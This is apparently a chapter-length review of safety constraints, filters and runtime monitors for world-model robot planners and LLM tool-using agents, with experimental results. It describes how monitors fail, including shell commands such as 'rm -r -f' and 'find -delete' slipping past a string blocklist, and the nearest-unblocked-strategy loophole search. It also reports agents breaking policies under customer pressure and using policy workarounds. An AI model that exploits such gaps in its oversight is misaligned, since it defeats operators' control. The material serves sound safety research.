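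### Wrong predictions and wrong labels

Two kinds of error can let a dirty robot into the laboratory. The predictor may be wrong, for example by predicting that the robot is clean after a wash at a dry basin. Or the prediction may be right, but the classifier may give a positive score to a dirty robot in B.

Prediction errors can compound, which *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) lists among the limitations of Dreamer and its relatives. If each prediction adds an error of up to 1 mm to the robot's position and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the error after *T* steps can reach (1.1ᵀ − 1)/0.1 mm. That is 16 mm after 10 steps and 1.16 m after 50. If the existing error did not grow, the maximum after 50 steps would be 50 mm.

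Even if errors do not compound, the chance of a violation grows with the length of the plan. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an unnoticed violation, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 10 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 39% over 50. Keeping that chance below 5% over 50 steps requires lowering the chance per step to about 0.1%.

Planning again from a new image removes the accumulated prediction error, but it does not correct a wrong label. If the encoder gives a clean robot and a dirty one the same latent state, no classifier that uses this state can tell them apart. This can happen because the encoder was trained for prediction, and dirt may make little difference to the next image.

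Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested for this with a ball in a simulated maze. A block somewhere in the maze appeared only in the camera image. Before each action, which consisted of five pushes, a safety filter (a program that can override the planner) checked whether the ball would hit a wall or the block and, if so, made it brake instead. They compared three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model; adding a label predictor to the world model's training, as the 2024 system SafeDreamer did; and training a separate encoder on the labels alone.

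Conformal calibration sets each filter's threshold. It uses the scores of hazardous actions held out from training to place the threshold so that a new hazard from the same distribution has at most a 2% probability of passing the filter.

| | Finished world model | Labels in its training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
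| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters come out at about 2% overall, as the theorem predicts, but the first lets through more than one in seven of the hazards that the block causes. Mootz and colleagues also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The first filter told none of the pairs apart, the second 10% and the third 86%. The first two filters would therefore enforce the rule "never touch the block" much less reliably than the 2% suggests.

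The guarantee is statistical and applies to one hazardous action at a time. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty proposed hazardous actions gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The theorem also assumes that new hazards resemble the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner instead chooses actions by search, which can steer towards states where the model errs. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that a safety policy trained inside a world model can also exploit such errors.

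### Shields and predicted costs

The idea of overriding a learned agent is older than these filters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a rule in temporal logic and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the environment. A program then uses both to compute which actions keep the rule satisfiable whatever the environment does next. The resulting shield monitors the agent and replaces any action that isn't permitted with one that is.

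For the five-room building, the abstraction could be the ten states from the planning model. When a dirty robot in A proposes to enter B, the shield could make it wash instead. The shield works regardless of how the agent chose its action, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands. In the experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned better.

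This guarantee is proved only relative to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main downside is that it needs such an abstract model. A robot that has only a camera also needs a reliable way to tell which abstract state it is in, which brings back the problem of wrong labels.

Other methods use the world model's predictions in place of the abstraction. One, SQRL, learns to estimate the risk that an action will later lead to a violation, and overrides the action if the risk exceeds a threshold. Nakamura and colleagues tested a version of it in simulation, with an arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. Its Dreamer policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling them.

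| Control of the arm (50 runs each) | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold prevented only three more accidents in fifty runs, and the arm then failed to finish most of its tasks. These results, and those of Nakamura and colleagues' reachability filter in the last row, are measured and come with no guarantee.

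### Finding traps in a latent space

The failure classifier detects a toppled block only after it has fallen, when it is too late to prevent the failure. Similarly, a dirty robot in room E cannot be kept out of the laboratory if a conveyor belt in that room carries it there. Symbolic planners compute traps to identify early the states from which failure is unavoidable, and a reachability filter does something similar in a latent space.

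Its central part is a value function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(*f*(z, a)) }.

V(z) is the lowest score the robot will encounter if it starts in z and always chooses the safest action. If V(z) is negative, the robot will enter a forbidden state whatever it does.

In the building with the conveyor belt, suppose the classifier gives −1 to a dirty robot in B and +1 to every other state. A dirty robot in E scores +1 because it has not yet reached B. But every action from E leads to B, so V = min{1, −1} = −1. A dirty robot in D has V = +1, because it can go back to A and wash. A filter that blocks every action leading to a state with negative V therefore keeps the dirty robot out of E.

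These are the same states that Schmalz and Jain's backward search marks as unsafe. They match traps less exactly, because traps also depend on the goal and V does not. If the conveyor belt is off, V is positive for a dirty robot in E, so the filter lets the robot enter E even though the robot can never complete its delivery.

A symbolic planner can compute V exactly by going through the states. A latent state in Nakamura and colleagues' system consists of 544 numbers, so they approximate V with a neural network. They encode an observation from the recorded data, let the world model predict what follows, and train V and a fallback policy on these predictions by reinforcement learning. Training this way requires no further real accidents. At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state, allows the proposed action if V for that state is above a small threshold, and otherwise hands control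 to the fallback policy.

In one recorded run with the blocks, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they lay on the table. Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a simpler task, steering a car around an obstacle, where they could compare its results with the correct answer. From 250 starting states in which an exact controller can avoid a crash, the filter avoided one in 240 using images. A version that had the car's true position and dynamics avoided one in 246.

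Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A policy that had learned to grasp the bag by the wrong end spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked on bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the predictor could not accurately predict how they would move.

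The filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong. It also protects only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data must include accidents. For the Skittles, this required 150 demonstrations in which the arm spilled some. Safe action model learning, by contrast, needed no record of a contaminated laboratory.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

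World models can be badly wrong about situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never included it inside a forbidden region. When the planner evaluated a route into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that learns from such predictions treats the route as safe.

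Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. Let *u* be the disagreement and ε the largest value that counts as familiar. UNISafe replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − *u*) },

where κ is a positive constant. The score is now negative for known failures and also for unfamiliar transitions, and V is computed as before.

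In 1,000 simulated runs, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack without bringing down the top one. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, in 30% with the original reachability filter, and in 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.

Like safe action model learning, UNISafe forbids actions that the recorded data do not support, but it cannot prove its predictions correct, because several networks can make the same wrong prediction. It guarantees statistically that it will classify most familiar transitions as familiar, which limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous actions the filter accepts.

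*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car, adding a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions still agreed with each other, so UNISafe did not detect the change and the car crashed.

Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next image. It uses recent differences to calculate a radius for the likely error, up to a preset maximum. It then searches for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next prediction and intervenes if that value is too low. When the car reached the slippery patch, the differences grew, which increased the radius, and the filter steered the car away in time.

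Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled the robot.

The theorem behind the method limits how often the real error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, this can happen in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/*T* of the steps in a run of *T* steps, or 47 steps in a 100-step run. The limit holds with 95% probability if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal state that the filter is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee. It detects an error only after the robot has acted on the wrong prediction.

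*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) aims for a guarantee about a whole plan. Its planner, SLS², computes a region around each predicted latent state that should contain the real one. It allows a plan only if every region stays close to the calibration data and lies within the states that a calibrated classifier labels as safe. The planner also chooses corrections for the robot to make along the way, which keep the regions from growing too fast.

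To keep the chance of a prediction error outside these regions below δ over *T* steps, Nath and colleagues limit the chance at each step to δ/*T*. For a 5% chance over 50 steps, the limit is 0.1% per step, and calibration needs at least 999 recorded transitions. With fewer, the error bound is infinite and the planner can't certify anything. Nath and colleagues report fewer violations and more goals reached than with earlier methods, in simulation and on real robots. The guarantee is statistical and assumes that errors during execution follow the same distribution as the calibration errors. They try to ensure this by collecting the data from varied runs, but a planner that favours unusual actions could still violate the assumption.

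### Temporal rules over latent states

The filters described so far enforce avoid conditions. To enforce a rule such as "sign the register before entering B", the planner or monitor must also track which conditions held earlier.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces fluents with distances to reference images. A condition such as "the gripper is not holding the object" counts as true if the current latent state lies within a threshold of the nearest reference image that shows it. Operators such as "always" and "until" work as usual. In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The fourth distance exceeds the threshold, so the rule that the gripper must never hold the object fails at that step, when the gripper has grasped it.

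In tests on several manipulation tasks, the monitor mostly agreed with one that knew the true state. It raises alerts but does not choose actions. *AnySafe* (2025) controls a robot using a reference image, supplied by the user, of what to avoid. Its reachability filter, trained on many such images, adapts to the user's image without retraining.

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train small networks called probes to recover named fluents, such as the position of an object, from the latent state. A logic program applies the rules to these fluents, and the planner prunes any action predicted to break a rule.

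In their simulation, an arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The middle cell is forbidden unless a sign is green, and the sign turns green only after the cube has visited a yellow cell. This resembles the register rule. Each planner made 400 runs. The table counts a run as compliant if no part of the cube entered the middle cell, whatever the sign showed:

| Treatment of a predicted violation | Goal reached | Stayed out of the middle cell |
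|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Add a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Prune the action | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Under the full set of rules, the pruning planner complied in 64.7% of runs. When it received the cube's true position from the simulator, it complied in 93%. Most of the violations therefore came from errors in the learned predictions and probes. These errors averaged 3.1 cm, but one in a hundred exceeded 19 cm, which is more than the 13.3 cm width of a cell. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%.

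The errors also caused false alarms. One rule required the arm to push the cube out of the middle cell if the cube had entered it. This rule was triggered 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the cell.

The definition of the rule mattered as much as the accuracy of the model. When only the centre of the cube was counted, the same runs of the pruning planner stayed out of the middle cell 94.8% of the time instead of 65.5%. "Not in the middle cell" fits both readings, so an engineer has to choose one. Waldner and colleagues measured these rates but did not prove a bound on violations.

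### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's objection

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, wants to build constraints into planners with world models from the start. He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and his slides for an April 2026 lecture hosted by Brown University present it as a long-term vision. In this design, a world model predicts the outcomes of actions, a search finds actions that achieve the task, and "guardrail objectives implement safety constraints" (LeCun, 2026). LeCun is also executive chairman of the company AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026), which says its planned systems will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails".

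The word "objectives" leaves open whether a guardrail is a hard constraint or a penalty that the planner weighs against the task. In Waldner and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for crossing the forbidden cell equalled half a cell of progress towards the goal, so the planner crossed it whenever it expected to gain more than that. A larger penalty would have kept it out more often, but neither a penalty nor pruning works if the model fails to predict the violation.

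Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different problem in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun's 2022 paper puts the built-in costs into a module called Intrinsic Cost, which Byrnes compares to innate human drives such as the aversion to pain. LeCun expects the design to lead to AI that is controllable and even empathetic. Byrnes argues that this is possible only if someone solves the hard technical problem of what to put into that module. His objection would hold even if the world model predicted perfectly, because the planner would still minimize whatever costs the module contains.

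A published response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture to address Byrnes's points. (H-JEPA is the type of world model in LeCun's design.) It concedes that the design is not provably safe, but adds that neither are most other approaches, including training with human feedback. For situations unlike the training data, it suggests that people and AI systems continually align their world models with each other.

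The comparison with other approaches is fair, but it does not answer Byrnes's claim that the problem is unsolved, since he does not say that others have solved it. The experiments with safety filters do not answer him either. Their designers could collect pictures of spilled sweets and toppled blocks because everyone agrees on what those look like, but a guardrail against harming people would need examples of harm that no camera image shows, such as deception.

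## Constraints on language-model planners and tool-using agents

A language model can receive a safety rule as an ordinary sentence, without fluents or labelled images. Many language models also work as agents that call tools, which are programs that look up a booking, send an email or run a command. An operator can state the rule and rely on the model to comply, check the model's plan before execution, or block forbidden tool calls at run time.

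### Telling the model the rule

In *LEXICON*, Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models plan under PDDL3 constraints stated in English. Their program takes a planning problem without constraints, finds a shortest plan, and adds constraints that rule out that plan but leave the problem solvable. It then compiles the constraints away with a version of TCORE and computes the length of the shortest valid plan. Templates turn the problem into English, and a plan validator checks the model's answer against the compiled problem.

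In one example, an agent in a small grid world has to reach a red ball. A green door must stay locked throughout, and if the agent is ever in room 1, a purple box must be in room 3 then or later. The agent starts in room 1, so it has to move the box. The shortest plan has 4 actions without the constraints and 14 with them. DeepSeek R1 violated the box constraint by leaving the box where it was. OpenAI's o3 violated an action precondition, not an added constraint, by trying to pick up the box without facing it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same by trying to drop an object where there was a door.

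The study covered five models that reason at length before answering (these three, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) and four that do not. Performance fell sharply as the number of constraints rose. In the block-stacking domain, o3 found a shortest valid plan this often:

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest valid plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

With ten constraints, most models failed to find a valid plan for most problems. Constraint violations explain only part of this, because problems with more constraints also need longer plans.

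The newest of these models, GPT-5, came out in 2025, but later models also break written rules. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, gave four models a written policy and a set of tools, with nothing to enforce the policy. The tasks came from airline and retail customer service and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of more general computer work. The table shows the share of tasks that each model handled without breaking a rule:

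| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.0% | 86.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0% | 90.4% | 51.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 88.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 87.7% | 55.8% |

Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6, which may do better.

Language-model agents may follow a policy much less often when a user asks for something it forbids. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a retailer's policy in 93% of ordinary conversations but in only 24% of those where the customer wanted something the policy prohibits. In one case, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account.

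A language model used as a planner has to infer any safety rule that its input doesn't state. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models robot tasks in PDDL. The files contained facts such as "a child is near the table", but not the rule that putting a knife there is dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro found a working plan for 99.6% of the tasks, yet over 28% of its plans were dangerous. Fewer than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working plans were safe. When the files also described the dangers, ordinary planners could find a safe plan for every task.

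### From a policy to a formula over tool calls

To enforce a rule, a program needs a formal version of it. Suppose an airline requires its agent to check that a customer has not yet flown any part of a trip before cancelling the reservation. Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, expresses this as

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: No-Flown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true.

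Every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c′* that checked the same reservation and returned "true". The symbol ≺ means "comes before". The formula describes a trace, which is the sequence of calls so far with their inputs and results.

A modeller could write nearly the same rule in PDDL3:

```
(forall (?r - reservation)
  (sometime-before (cancelled ?r) (confirmed-unflown ?r)))
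```

This version concerns states, so it needs two marker fluents to record the calls. It also needs a list of all reservations in the problem file, whereas Soteria compares whatever reservation numbers appear in the trace. Soteria can also require a value to come from a particular earlier call. For example, it can require a refund amount to come from the reservation record, so the agent can't make one up.

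Here is how the formula applies to one conversation about reservation 123:

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| look up 123 | allow |
| cancel 123 | block, because there has been no check |
| No-Flown for 456, which returns "true" | allow |
| cancel 123 | block, because the check was for another reservation |
| No-Flown for 123, which returns "true" | allow |
| cancel 123 | allow |

Like `sometime-before`, the formula accepts an old check. If the agent checks at nine, the customer's first flight leaves at ten, and the agent cancels at eleven, this sequence satisfies both versions of the rule. The airline would need another condition specifying how recent the check must be.

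### Blocking calls as the model makes them

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, enforces such formulas at run time. Developers write rules with operators such as `Before` and `After`, which Agent-C translates into first-order logic. When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model try again. With open-weight models, it can return to an earlier point in the partly generated call, which takes less computation than starting over.

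With Agent-C, every model tested complied in every conversation, even when customers pushed for forbidden actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ordinary airline tasks, compliance rose from 70% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 42.0% to 43.5%. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, compliance on retail tasks rose from 38% to 100%, and successful completion rose from 26% to 53%.

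The solver's test is optimistic because it requires only that some continuation satisfy the constraints. Suppose an agent must delete every file it uploads, but may delete one only after an approval tool has returned "yes". Agent-C allows the upload because the tool could return "yes". If the tool then returns "no", the agent must delete the file but is not allowed to.

Other systems use simpler checks. A rule in AgentSpec names an action that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response such as rejecting the call. Agent Behavioral Contracts checks preconditions and conditions that must hold throughout. NeMo Guardrails and DynaGuard have a language model judge each call, so their decisions can be wrong even when the policy is clear. On the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, Kamath and colleagues measured compliance of 84% using AgentSpec and 77% using DynaGuard.

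An agent may also respond to a blocked call by repeating it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that also suggests what to do next. The monitor treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines their results. It uses this game to work out which calls make a violation unavoidable and which bring the agent closer to finishing. For example, if an agent tries to book a train too early, the monitor returns the rule that the call would have broken and the call the agent should make first.

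Anand and colleagues counted a task as solved only if all five attempts succeeded. The share of airline tasks solved rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, it rose from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Checking the whole plan first

A monitor checks only one proposed call at a time. Soteria also has the language model write a plan, and checks it before the agent calls any tool. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which also checks whole plans against temporal rules.

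Soteria's plans are not fixed sequences, because the right call often depends on earlier results. A plan is a set of named stages, each with at most one call and conditions that determine the next stage. The following faulty plan, adapted from He and colleagues, cancels a reservation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours:

| Stage | Call | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | get the reservation | Check age |
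| Check age | compute the hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | none | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | cancel the reservation | Done |

"Done" and "Not permitted" end the plan. Soteria uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three things:

- **Contracts.** Each tool has a contract that specifies what inputs it accepts and what it guarantees about its output. Every call in the plan must have acceptable inputs.
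- **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. If the two conditions were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have no next stage.
- **Policy.** Every path to an end of the plan must satisfy every formula. The plan above fails because it can cancel without a No-Flown check.

The verifier checks the plan against every result that the contracts allow, so its task resembles checking a strategy whose actions can have several outcomes. To keep this manageable, Soteria forbids loops and lets a plan use prewritten sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. Dafny verifies each sub-plan once, then uses only its contract when verifying the larger plan.

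When a check fails, the language model gets the error message and can revise its plan up to eight times. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans with sub-plans eventually passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If a plan still fails, Soteria uses the version that passed the most checks and warns the agent about the checks it failed.

The agent receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in, but it does not have to follow it. A monitor therefore checks each call against the contracts and formulas and blocks any violation. (There is also a strict mode, which allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.) Adding the components one at a time shows how much the monitor matters. These results are for GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks:

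| Components | Tasks completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 44% | 13 |
| with verification | 46% | 10 |
| with sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 |
| with the monitor as well | 60% | 0 |

Verification alone hardly reduced the violations, since a correct plan does not help if the agent departs from it.

### Rules that require a later call

One of the Toolathlon rules requires the agent to read back every file it writes:

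∀*c*: Write. ∃*c′*: Read. *c* ≺ *c′* ∧ *c′*.path = *c*.path.

This corresponds to `sometime-after`, a liveness property, so blocking calls cannot enforce it.

To ensure that an agent reads back every file it writes, Soteria relies mainly on checking the plan. Its verifier rejects any plan in which the agent could write a file and finish without reading it back. When the agent finishes, the monitor also checks the trace for missing reads. An agent can still leave a file unread if it departs from its plan or reaches the 100-step limit just after a write.

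There is no plan for Agent-C to check. If the model tries to stop before making a required call, Agent-C can end the run with an error, and its proof of compliance does not cover such runs. MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding, but only until the agent reaches a preset number of calls.

### Soteria on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 Toolathlon tasks. They compared it with no enforcement, NeMo Guardrails, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. Soteria had no violations with any of the four models, while no baseline kept more than 93% of the tasks in any group free of violations. The next table gives the share of tasks completed without a violation, first for the best baseline and then for Soteria:

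| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Much of Opus's gain on retail tasks comes from better task completion rather than safety, because Soteria's plan specifies when to act. Without Soteria, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one.

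On Toolathlon, enforcement with Soteria reduced the share of tasks Opus completed from 30.2% to 18.6%. The 30.2% includes tasks completed with violations.

The advantage over AgentSpec is also less certain than it appears in the table. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4 mini on the airline tasks, with three revisions per plan instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

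He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so zero violations should be expected for rules it can enforce. The result shows that the software works, but it can't show that the formulas capture the policy. *AgentLTL* (2026) also uses a single language for enforcement and evaluation, so a mistake in a rule could go unnoticed in both.

### A guarantee about calls

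A short induction proves that a monitor works, and Kamath and colleagues give one for Agent-C. If the trace so far can still satisfy the rules, and the monitor allows only calls that preserve this, then the trace can still satisfy them after the next call. As with a checked plan, the guarantee does not depend on how the model chose the call, so it holds even if a customer has manipulated the model.

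Unlike the earlier proof for planners, this argument does not require a correct action model, because the monitor reads the calls that have occurred instead of predicting states. It does require that the agent can act only through monitored tools. A fixed list of tools ensures this and gives the agent a closed set of actions, each of which can have its own rules.

However, the proof covers only the calls, not their consequences. Soteria's rules for sending an email on Toolathlon require a subject, some text, and a recipient address that contains "@". An email that sends one customer's medical records to another customer can satisfy all three rules.

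Rules that depend on a tool's result also work only if that result is true. If the No-Flown tool reads an outdated database, the agent can obey the formula and still cancel a trip that the customer has partly flown. Soteria's verification assumes that the contracts describe the tools correctly. The monitor stops the run if a result contradicts a contract, but by then the call may already have changed something. Agent-C can look up facts directly in the tools' data, but it assumes that nothing else is changing that data. MENTOR uses a language model to interpret results written in ordinary language, so a misreading could lead MENTOR to allow the wrong call.

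### Mistakes in the formulas

He et al. used 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted them, and people checked them against the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per domain. He et al. later audited their results and still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones.

The published airline formulas still seem to have gaps. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount without checking whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. The monitor would therefore allow an agent to pay three passengers $300 for a delay instead of $150.

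The 24 formulas have another gap, similar to the case of the robot that wiped its dirt onto the crate. The airline lets customers cancel any business-class reservation. In a run without enforcement, GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled the trip, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. As published, the formulas would still allow this if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and made the No-Flown check.

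Language models can write formulas without human correction, just as they can write PDDL files, and the risks are similar. MENTOR has one model translate the policy into formulas and another write example traces, and the two revise their work until they agree. Anand and colleagues note that agreement does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

Rules that are too general cause false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that generic rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

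### A shell among the tools

Some Toolathlon tasks give the agent a terminal. The terminal is a single entry on the list of tools, but it accepts any command, including one that runs a program the agent has just written, so the list no longer limits the agent to a fixed set of actions.

Soteria has two rules for the terminal. The first forbids commands that contain `rm -rf` or one of three similar strings for deleting files. The second forbids commands that contain both `rm` and the ending of a protected file type, such as `.csv`. Applied literally, they give these results:

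| Command | What it does | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf reports` | deletes the folder | block |
| `rm -r -f reports` | deletes the folder | allow |
| `find reports -delete` | deletes the folder | allow |
| `python transform.py sales.csv` | runs a script on a spreadsheet | block, because "transform" contains "rm" |

An agent can also use the shell to get around the rules for other tools. Soteria requires the agent to read back a file after using the file-writing tool, but that formula does not cover files written by a shell command. Adding more forbidden strings would not solve the problem, because a script can do the same thing under any name. An operator could instead permit only a few commands with restricted inputs. This would close the set of actions again, but the agent could no longer use the shell for unanticipated tasks.

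## Whether constraints can bind a planner in an open-ended world

A proof that a hard constraint prevents a harm assumes that the model includes everything relevant. In an open-ended domain, new objects, actions and effects can occur that no model lists in advance, so the proof no longer applies. For example, an agent with a shell can run programs that did not exist when its operator wrote the rules. A robot in a building has fewer options, but people bring in new machines, move furniture and fit the robot with new tools.

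In the five-room building, "every plan satisfies the rule" is a statement about sequences of eleven known actions. Without a final list of actions, it could mean any of the following:

- **Every plan that is valid in the current model satisfies the rule.** This stays true however many actions someone adds, because a plan that breaks a hard constraint is not valid. But it says nothing about effects that the model omits.
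- **Whatever the robot does in the real building, no dirt gets into the laboratory.** This is what the owners want. Nobody can prove it by checking each action, because the list of actions has no end.
- **No dirt gets in under some stated condition.** For example, the claim might hold with a certain probability, or as long as the robot uses only familiar actions.

### An action nobody modelled

Suppose a technician fits the robot with a fan that blows the dirt off its body in two minutes. If the robot uses the fan in A, next to the open door to B, some of the dust lands on the laboratory floor. Each move still takes 5 minutes, so using the fan and then going through B to C takes 12 minutes. The detour through D and E takes 15 and washing first takes 40. What a planner that minimizes time does depends on the model:

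| What the model contains | Fastest allowed plan | Dust in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| no fan | detour | no |
| the fan, with the effect "not dirty" | fan, then through B | yes |
| also a fluent for dust on the laboratory floor | fan, then through B | yes, and the predicted trajectory shows it |
| also a rule against dust on that floor | detour | no |

The planner can't propose using the fan if the model doesn't include it. Once someone adds the fan, the lack of a fluent for the floor becomes a problem. Rules can use only the model's vocabulary, so no rule about states can distinguish a dusty laboratory from a clean one. The modeller could ban the fan itself, but only someone who already knew about the dust would think to do so.

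Adding the fluent and the rule solves the problem for the fan, but the next new tool may have an effect that even the enlarged vocabulary cannot express.

### Blocking one route leaves similar ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls a related problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that ranks option X as best. If someone adds a penalty P meant to exclude X and everything like it, the system may then choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. The same can happen with a hard constraint, because it also excludes only the cases it describes.

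In the building, X is any quick way to make the robot count as clean while its dirt still ends up in the laboratory. The modeller extended the rule to dirty crates because the robot could wipe itself on the crate. The fan is the next such trick, and if the modeller bans it in A, a plastic sheet over the dirty parts might keep the sensor from detecting the dirt. The direct route takes 10 minutes and the detour takes 15, so the planner will use any trick that the rule allows and that takes less than five minutes.

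A stronger search finds more of these tricks. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1% chance of being fast enough, making the robot count as clean and escaping the rule all at once. A planner that considers ten candidates has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of finding at least one that works, and with 500 candidates the chance is over 99%. In a fixed model, better search can exploit only the loopholes the model already contains, but in an open-ended domain, a capable system can also discover new actions and add them to its model.

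*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three preconditions for the problem to keep recurring. The system must choose actions for their results, so a substitute can serve the same purpose. The domain must be too rich for anyone to check every option similar to the forbidden one. The designers must lack a complete definition of what they value in that domain.

A ban on playing in the centre square of tic-tac-toe avoids this problem, because one can check the other eight squares and confirm that none plays almost the same role. Chess is too large for such a check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning. A rule against poisoning people allows neither an exhaustive check nor an exact definition. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated.

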